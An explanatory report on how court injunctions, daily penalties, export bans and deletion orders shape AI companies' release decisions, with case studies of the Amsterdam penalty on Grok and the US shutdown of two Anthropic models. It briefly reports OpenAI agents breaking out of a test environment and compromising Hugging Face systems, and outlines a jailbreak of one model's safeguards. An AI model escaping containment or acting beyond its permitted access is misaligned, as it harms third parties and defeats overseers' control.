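# How court orders, daily penalties, bans and recalls change the way AI companies decide to release models

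## Coercive orders and how AI companies decide to release a model

A coercive order is a binding demand from a court or public authority that a company stop selling a product, change it or take it back, with a penalty for disobeying. Car makers, drug companies and makers of medical devices have worked under such orders for decades. Judges, data protection authorities and the US government have begun to apply them to AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and image generators, only in the past few years. An order may also change who in the company approves a launch, how quickly staff can withdraw a model, and whether the people responsible for safety can delay a release.

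A coercive order concerns what a company does next. If the company obeys on the first day, it may owe nothing, but if it keeps disobeying, the bill or the punishment can grow. Damages, by contrast, compensate for past harm, and a one-off fine punishes a past breach. The company can pay either one and carry on.

A company that obeys a ban can lose more in profit than it pays in penalties. Suppose a chatbot earns €20,000 a day in profit in one country, and a court there bans it, with a penalty of €50,000 for each day the company disobeys. If the company obeys for 100 days, it pays no penalty but loses €2 million in profit.

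### The main forms

| Form | What the company must do | Who can issue it |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Do something or stop doing it; a preliminary injunction applies while the case is still undecided | A court |
| Daily penalty | Pay a sum for each day it disobeys an order, often up to a cap | Courts in countries such as the Netherlands and France, and some regulators |
| Distribution ban | Not offer the product in some place or to some group of users | A court, a data protection authority or a government department |
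| Withdrawal | Stop further supply | A court or a product-safety or medicines regulator |
| Recall | Stop supply and also deal with what users already have | A vehicle-safety or product-safety regulator, though companies start most recalls themselves |
| Consent decree | Carry out a settlement it has agreed to | A court, which adopts the settlement as its own order and can enforce it |
| Deletion order | Destroy a model, or the data behind it | A court or a consumer or data protection authority |

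A court enforces an injunction through its contempt power, which lets it punish people who disobey. A judge can fine a company, raise the fine until it complies and, in serious cases, jail the individuals responsible.

Withdrawing a product from sale and recalling units already sold are very different steps for a car, but nearly the same for most AI models. Users of a hosted chatbot hold no copy of the model, so the company does both by switching off access. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may have downloaded them, and no order to the developer will bring those copies back.

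The standard example of a deletion order comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, a California company whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition in the app and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop face-recognition services for business customers. The final order, in May 2021, required the company to delete photos from deactivated accounts, the face data of users who had not consented, and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. Everalbum paid no fine, but it lost those models and algorithms. Violating the order could also bring daily penalties, because the FTC's governing statute treats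 each day of continuing disobedience to a final order as a separate offence.

Everalbum's order rested on ordinary consumer law, and AI-specific law still adds little. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. A company that receives an order may therefore have to work out much of the response for itself.

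### How three companies decide

In the United States, no regulator licenses an AI model before launch. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory preclearance. Each company therefore controls its own launch gate, the point a model cannot pass until it has undergone set tests and named people have approved it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for this gate. The rules are good evidence of what the companies have promised, but much weaker evidence of what happens when they launch a model.

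The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report. They test what the models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards, and explain whether they think the benefits justify the remaining risk of catastrophe. The threats they cover include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that Anthropic relies on, and the automation of AI research. Other staff then look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on the assessment and on any launch that depends on it.

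The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can appoint directors, hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The reviewers may publish their disagreement but have no veto.

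On paper, the Responsible Scaling Officer has safety authority, meaning the power to delay or stop a release rather than only advise on it. The extent of that authority is uncertain because the officer decides jointly with the chief executive, and the policy doesn't say what happens if they disagree. The reports also appear every three to six months rather than with every launch, although Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

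In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite made that commitment conditional. Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Its reason is that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same concern applies to coercive orders, since an order against one company leaves its rivals free to sell.

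OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

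A release at OpenAI goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. It can ask for more evidence first, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model.
3. If the model is High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before launch. If it is Critical, OpenAI needs them during development as well.
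4. Staff report on the safeguards. The group recommends launch, asks for further tests, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The Safety Advisory Group advises, and leadership can overrule it. In the legal framework, OpenAI rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce that risk, but OpenAI also decides what level is acceptable. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks in the EU, so it is a likely recipient of any European order.

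Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds its rules around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes how staff identify risks, analyse what the model can do and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, added tracked capability levels in some areas. According to ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must review and approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before a broad launch. This body can stop a launch, but its members work for the company. Frontier Risk's commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends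 on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

The tests follow no common standard, so a judge who orders a company to make a model safe has no agreed measure to put in the order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and cover narrow systems.

### Gates, rollbacks and the people who can say no

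Launch gates, safety authority and rollback capacity matter under every coercive order, whether the product is a chatbot or a car. Rollback capacity is the company's practical ability to restrict, replace or switch off a released model quickly.

Companies publish much less about rollbacks than about launches. OpenAI has an incident response plan, and its Frontier Governance Framework lists notification from a regulator as one way the company may learn of an incident. OpenAI promises to contain incidents where necessary, but it gives no time limit for withdrawing a model and doesn't say who can order a withdrawal. In its research systems, OpenAI can stop models from producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's November account of its safeguards.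 Withdrawing a product with customers in many countries is harder than stopping a model in a research system.

Speed matters, but so does the ability to restrict a model selectively. A company loses far less by removing one function or one group of users than by switching everything off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

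Perez offers some evidence on how often the capacity or the authority is missing. Two language models from different laboratories coded 1,213 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps). Recorded incidents are not a representative sample of AI use, so the 80 per cent should not be read as a general rate. The split is still useful because an order can immediately supply missing legal authority but not missing engineering.

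The position of safety staff is harder to see from outside, and at OpenAI it is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI will also have four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models and safeguards from within, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found this pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Even full access would only let the assessors see a problem, not stop a release.

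Companies also change their release gates without being ordered to, which makes the effect of an order hard to isolate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating, the first Critical rating the company had given any model. By then OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety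 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, presents the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. If a court had issued an order to Anthropic that same week, the pause would have looked like its result. A change that follows an order is therefore weak evidence that the order caused it. Showing that it did takes further evidence, such as a term of the order that requires the change or an internal document that gives the order as the reason.

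### When it pays to disobey

The incentive a daily penalty creates comes down to simple arithmetic. Let g be the profit a company makes each day by continuing the banned conduct, over and above what it would make by obeying. Let p be the daily penalty, and q the chance that the other side can prove that day's breach. The expected penalty for the day is p × q, so the company gains from continuing if

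g > p × q

The chatbot earns a profit of €20,000 a day, and the penalty is €50,000 for each day the company disobeys. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the breach will be proved, the expected penalty is €30,000 a day. The company can expect to lose €10,000 for each day it disobeys, so it should comply.

A cap changes this, because a total penalty that cannot exceed K stops growing after K/p days of proved breach. With a cap of €2 million, that is 40 days. Since the other side proves only six days of breach in ten, the company reaches the cap after about 67 days on average, when it is roughly €667,000 worse off than if it had obeyed. Each further day of disobedience costs it nothing and brings in €20,000, so it breaks even 100 days (K/g) after the breach began and gains from then on. Without a cap, it would never break even. A patient company can therefore profit from defying an order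 whose penalty is capped, even when it loses money every day before reaching the cap.

The same reasoning applies before launch. Two more weeks of testing would cost this company €280,000 in delayed profit. If skipping the tests adds a 20 per cent chance of an order that takes the chatbot off the market for 100 days, the expected loss is €400,000, so waiting is cheaper. The prospect of an order could therefore strengthen a launch gate, but only if managers believe that the order might come.

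The formula understates the incentive to obey because it omits several consequences of defiance. Customers and investors may leave a company that openly defies a court. A judge may treat the defiance as contempt, and directors may become personally liable. Once the penalty reaches its cap, the court can also issue a new order with a higher penalty, which would ruin the 100-day plan. For a large company, these consequences may matter more than the penalty itself.

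The weak point is q, the chance of proof, because the company holds the logs and test results and can lower q without fixing anything. If it cuts q from 60 to 30 per cent by keeping quiet, the expected penalty falls from €30,000 to €15,000 a day. That is less than the daily profit, so disobeying the order is profitable from the start. Withholding a known problem from an authority is concealment, but a company can also avoid running the test, so that it has no result to withhold.

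Employees make both harder if they can speak. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to showing at least 200 employees unredacted Risk Reports, accepting anonymous reports of breaches and protecting those who make them. OpenAI also has a policy for raising concerns. But in the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired the week before, write that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute that involved no coercive order. If they are right about the fear, an authority trying to prove a breach at OpenAI would have fewer people willing to help.

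## The Amsterdam court's daily penalty on Grok

On 26 March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam ordered the companies behind Grok, a chatbot that also makes and edits images, to stop it producing child sexual abuse material and sexual images that undress real people without their permission. Each company must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that this was the first binding injunction by a European court on an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent.

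The order binds three companies. xAI develops Grok and offers it through an app, a website and the social network X. X Internet Unlimited Company, based in Dublin, runs X in the European Economic Area and Britain, and X Corp runs it everywhere else. xAI merged with X, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX then bought the combined business, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, brought the case.

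### From launch to ruling

According to the judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026), Musk announced on or around 29 December 2025 that X users could edit images on the platform with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which 23,338 appeared to show children. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) reports that researchers examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted to X and scaled up the results. Only 101 images in the sample appeared to show sexualised minors, so sampling error alone could make the estimate for children about a fifth too high or too low.

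The companies added restrictions in stages. They say xAI strengthened its filters against sexualised images of minors on 4 January. Image generation became a paid feature on 9 January, and on 14 January X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Two days later the Guardian reported that it could still make and post videos of real people in revealing clothing. xAI said it tightened the safeguards for real people again on 20 January.

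Offlimits sent the companies a formal demand on 4 February and at first received no answer. On 19 February it applied for a hearing. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either kind of material. At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits told the lawyers that its own tests had shown the opposite, and they asked for details so that the companies could investigate. After the meeting, Offlimits used Grok to produce a sexualised video of a real person and images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. It sent examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

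### What each company must do

| Company | What it must stop |
|---|---|
| xAI | Generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit permission; making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Offering Grok on X for as long as Grok breaks either of those bans |
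| X Corp | Offering Grok on X for as long as Grok breaks the ban on undressing |

The order against X Corp is narrower because X Corp doesn't offer X in the Netherlands, and the judge had no jurisdiction over images of fictional people that circulate abroad.

Each company must also explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. The judgment sets no deadline for this, although Jahangir reported one of ten working days after service of the judgment. A company that sends no explanation owes the same €100,000 a day as one that breaks a ban. The money goes to Offlimits, and each company's total is capped at €10 million.

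The ban on undressing depends on where the person in the picture lives, so a user in Brazil who uses Grok to undress a Dutch resident in a photo can put xAI in breach. Offlimits (2026), the winning party, concludes that xAI may not offer the function anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where the people in photos live. The judge did not write this, but in practice xAI has to block the function for everybody or accept that some images will breach the order, unless it can recognise Dutch residents from their photographs.

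### Is €100,000 a day enough?

Each company reaches its cap after 100 days of breach. The three caps total €30 million, or about $34.6 million at the exchange rate in Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). SpaceX's AI business took in $2.56 billion between April and June 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That is about $28 million a day, so the most the three companies could owe under this order equals about 30 hours of that revenue.

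Revenue is a poor measure of the incentive, though, because much of it has nothing to do with undressing people, and some probably has nothing to do with Grok. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a contract under which Anthropic rents computing capacity from it for up to $1.25 billion a month. Nobody outside the company knows how much extra profit it makes by leaving the banned function in place.

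If all three companies disobeyed for a year and paid the full €30 million, they would need about €82,000 a day in extra profit to break even, roughly a third of one per cent of the AI revenue. Letting users undress Dutch residents in images probably earns less than that. But if xAI could comply only by withdrawing image editing worldwide, much more money would be at stake, and the penalty might be too small to deter them. The two X companies can avoid penalties under their own bans by taking Grok off X while xAI fixes it.

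The penalty is also the same whether Grok produces one forbidden image in a day or a thousand. xAI therefore saves nothing by cutting a thousand to ten, and avoids the €100,000 only by reaching zero. That is hard at Grok's scale, which was about 420,000 images a day posted to X in the period the researchers sampled. At that rate, a safeguard that failed once in a million images would let a forbidden one through every two or three days, although only a few of those would show Dutch residents.

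Offlimits would also have to prove the breaches. It can see public posts and run its own tests, but if the person in a test photo has agreed to take part, xAI could argue that Grok undressed nobody without permission. If Offlimits could prove a breach on only one day in ten, the companies would take about 1,000 days to reach their penalty caps.

In August, SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for litigation losses it considered probable (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The maximum Dutch penalty is less than a tenth of that sum. The filing doesn't isolate the cost of Grok. Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) lists privacy and intellectual property disputes alongside the sexualised deepfakes.

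The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX had also warned investors it could lose access to certain markets because of inquiries into such images. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) quotes the company as adding that such a loss "has occurred in the past". US law requires companies to disclose risks of this kind, so the warnings are good evidence that SpaceX's lawyers and managers had considered the risks, but not that anyone changed how Grok's features get approved.

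### Why the denial counted against the companies

The companies told the judge that they shared both of Offlimits' aims, but the two sides still disagreed about whether the safeguards worked and whether the companies needed a court order to make them keep their word. The judge found that the companies had given too little concrete evidence that the safeguards were effective, while Offlimits had shown good reason for doubt. Because these were preliminary proceedings, Offlimits only had to make its case plausible and did not have to prove how often Grok failed.

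The categorical denial particularly hurt the companies' case. The judge contrasted it with the video Offlimits made on 9 March and wrote that both dated from the same day, although the judgment's chronology puts the letter containing the denial three days earlier. The error makes little difference, because the companies repeated the denial in court after seeing the examples. The judge also treated the denial as a reason for the penalty. The companies had answered Offlimits late, rejected every suggestion of a problem and kept to that position even though, in the judge's view, their own arguments gave cause for concern.

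The companies argued that nobody can technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance, which is reasonable for a system that takes free text from millions of people. But they also claimed that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material at all, and the judge pointed out that the two claims were inconsistent. The judge also could not see why the January safeguards applied to Grok on X and on its website but apparently not to the standalone app.

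For their one check, the companies repeated the prompts Offlimits had used on 9 March, and Grok on X refused them. The judge found this insufficient. A refusal on a later day doesn't show what Grok did on 9 March, and the check covered only one of the ways to reach Grok.

xAI's remaining defence was that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is itself liable for them. As Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, summarises the point, the companies must prevent unlawful output even though other people write the prompts. xAI has continued to pursue users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first such case, according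 to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. A British member of parliament, Jess Asato, is asking the High Court in London to hold the developer liable instead, as Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, reports.

To persuade such a judge, a company would need dated test results for every version of the product, from before and after each new safeguard. It would have to report how many attempts got through, since a single success by the other side would disprove a claim that none can, and say what it had not tested. Results from outside testers would probably carry more weight than its own. The company could not put any of this together in the three days between a lawyer's letter and a meeting, so its staff would have to test and keep records before anyone complains.

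Admitting a failure rate can hurt a company's case, because the claimant can quote it. But it also lets the judge order something short of perfection, such as a maximum failure rate and regular tests. The companies ruled this out by claiming they had made the images impossible. The judge could then answer any worry that the penalty was too strict by pointing out that they would owe nothing if their claim was true.

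The ruling gives lawyers at any AI company a reason to ask engineers for test results before denying a problem. This is an inference about incentives, and no public document shows that xAI now works this way.

There may have been few results to ask for, given what is known about earlier safety work on Grok. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, citing the Washington Post, that internal documents indicate Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of their services. X had produced three annual reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

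PPC Land notes that the same law requires a platform to assess the risks before it introduces a feature that significantly changes them. This makes the assessment a condition of launch, but the company carries it out itself. The European Commission must decide whether X did so before 29 December. It opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 and had not concluded it by early December.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

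The companies told the judge that they had not tested prompts that mention the ages of minors, because the law prohibits it. The judge also counted this against them, reasoning that without such tests they could not be certain that Grok would refuse.

Both sides had a point. A developer that wants to obey the law has difficulty testing whether its safeguards block child sexual abuse material, because the tester creates that material whenever the safeguards fail. The most useful tests are therefore the ones most likely to end in a crime, and in some countries even a blocked attempt may be legally risky.

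A company can collect some evidence without taking that risk. It can run the filters with the image generator disconnected and count how many forbidden requests they let through. It can also test whether the model makes sexual images of fictional adults, which is lawful, and check the training data for illegal material. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show what the complete system would produce. The companies did not persuade the Amsterdam judge with evidence of this kind, so it is unclear how much it would count.

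A legal exemption would solve more of the problem. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce such material. But an exemption in one country has limited value to a company that works in several. British permission would not protect xAI's staff in California, where the company is based.

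The prohibition explains only half of the gap in the companies' evidence. No similar prohibition prevented them from testing whether Grok would undress adults, since employees could have volunteered photographs of themselves. Offlimits' clearest example also came from that part of the case. The judge did not decide whether the images of the fictional girl were illegal, because her age could not be established, and relied on them only to show that users could test the limits.

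A company's silence is hard to interpret here because the law may forbid testing. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the company is afraid of prosecution or would rather not know what testing would show.

### After the ruling

The order took effect at once, but its results are hard to see. By early December 2026, neither side appeared to have announced an appeal, a penalty payment or the written explanations that the companies owed to Offlimits. The companies may have complied, Offlimits may have been unable to prove a breach, or the two sides may have dealt with the matter privately.

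A Dutch appeal court can suspend enforcement of a penalty while it considers the case, so a company that expects a suspension has less reason to comply quickly. In a case about the recommendation systems on Facebook and Instagram, a judge ordered Meta to make changes or pay penalties, and the Court of Appeal Amsterdam suspended enforcement during the appeal. Its judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), came two weeks before the Grok ruling.

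The Guardian in January and Offlimits in March each found that Grok still produced sexualised images of real people after the companies had announced new safeguards. Their tests are strong evidence that those safeguards were inadequate, but they cannot show whether xAI obeyed the ruling, because both came before it.

Lawmakers have also banned AI tools that undress people. Minnesota passed the first such ban in the United States, and xAI challenged it as unconstitutional. In September a federal judge declined to block the ban while that case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). An EU ban took effect in the first week of December. The European Parliament had voted for its version earlier on the day of the Amsterdam judgment, so the ruling did not prompt the ban. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule and argues that it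 should first enforce those it had.

Little of what the companies did can be credited to the Dutch order, because so many authorities were involved. Every change to Grok that the judgment describes dates from January, before Offlimits had written its first letter. The judge linked those changes to the public outcry. Ireland's data protection authority and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, have also opened investigations, and the city of Baltimore and three teenagers in Tennessee had sued by the time of the ruling. If xAI has restricted Grok further since March, any of these could be the reason. From December, the EU ban is another possible reason.

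It is easier to credit the court with acting quickly. Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, and it got its order 35 days after applying for a hearing. The Commission's investigation, which began before Offlimits' demand, was still open ten months later. The judge also awarded Offlimits €2,226.57 in costs.

The order forbids certain output and requires an explanation, but it also doesn't require xAI to test a new image feature before launch or to give any particular person the power to stop one. A safety employee who wants to delay a feature can now point to a possible penalty of €100,000 a day. Management still makes the final decision, and power there is unusually concentrated. SpaceX told investors that after the listing Musk would be chief executive and chairman, hold about 82 per cent of the votes and control the election of the board.

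## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of an advanced AI model.

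Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters that blocked requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on advanced AI. It told federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before a wider release. Section 3(c) bars reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing. Perez concludes that the executive order gave the directive no legal basis. Commerce relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of sensitive technology.

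### How long Anthropic had

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

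Accounts of what happened next differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Washington time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that officials sought a voluntary withdrawal over a 24-hour period and waited about 75 minutes for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take their call.

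These accounts are easier to reconcile if the phone call is treated separately from the legal order. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2.30 p.m., nearly three hours before Anthropic received a written order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect at once. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., so Anthropic complied in less than five hours. The shutdown itself may have taken much less time, because senior staff were still arguing with officials for part of the day.

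Anthropic could withdraw a model quickly, but the administration complained that it had not wanted to. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Neither side has disclosed who at Anthropic decided to keep the models running that Friday, or whether the safety staff had a say.

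### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but it can't tell from the address whether a user in Boston is French or American. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

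Anthropic had some finer controls. It was already blocking users in hostile countries, according to Axios. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had also quickly cut off a global telecommunications company from Mythos a few weeks earlier, at the government's request. But it had no reliable way to check each person's nationality in real time.

With such a check, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in the US, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a vast number of people, and some foreigners would still have got through. If a service had 100 million foreign users and its check wrongly cleared one in a thousand, 100,000 people would have illegal access. A cautious lawyer might still advise shutting the service down for everyone.

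Lutnick's next letter, on 26 June, avoided this difficulty by licensing organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter allowed entities on an approved list to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic knows which organisation holds an account, so it could apply this rule without checking each user's nationality.

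| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of trusted partners | The public |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations, once Anthropic restored their access | Nobody |
| 1 July | The approved US organisations, while talks about other partners continued | The public, worldwide |

Anthropic could perhaps also have kept Fable 5 running but sent every request about computer security to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 already had filters for hacking requests, and Opus 4.8 was still available to handle them. This would have addressed much of the concern about hacking, but it would have breached the directive, which applied to the whole model regardless of what a foreign user asked it.

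Anthropic's other models kept working during the shutdown, so a business that could move its work to Opus 4.8 lost quality but not its whole service. Customers that had built products around Fable 5 had a harder time, and many may have had no remedy. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day shutdown was longer than the brief outages for which contracts usually give credits, but shorter than an outage that might let a customer terminate. The firm advises customers to seek a right to prompt notice and a supplier's plan for switching to another model. It expects some customers to insist on more than one supplier, in which case Anthropic could keep losing business after the models returned.

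The withdrawal also disrupted security work. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks. They included allies abroad, whose access the 26 June letter did not restore.

### What disobeying would have cost

In the letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation, which the government raises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also take away a company's right to export.

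Unlike the daily penalty in the Grok case, these sums have no overall cap. If officials counted each foreign user as a separate violation, 1,000 users could expose Anthropic to $300 million in civil penalties, nearly nine times the three Grok companies' combined maximum under the Dutch order. Breaches would also have been easy to prove, because any foreigner's continued access to Fable 5 would have been evidence against Anthropic. In the Grok case, Offlimits has to show that Grok made a forbidden image of someone the order covers.

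The possibility of prison also matters, because a company can't serve a prison sentence for an executive. Anthropic complied the same evening, even though it thought the directive was wrong and several lawyers thought it might be unlawful.

Anthropic had reasons beyond the statute to settle quickly. It was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that investors would have had to consider whether the government might switch off its models again.

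### Undisclosed findings and a narrow flaw

Commerce has not published the directive. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg also saw a copy and reported, in a story carried by News Times (2026), that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports would be consistent if the directive named the danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

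*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, fixing the flaw in Fable 5 with a better filter would not have resolved all of the government's concerns.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. It found that other models, including weaker ones of its own and some from competitors, could produce the results in Amazon's report. Before launch, government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also argued that no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if one narrow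 flaw justified a recall, companies would have to stop releasing new models.

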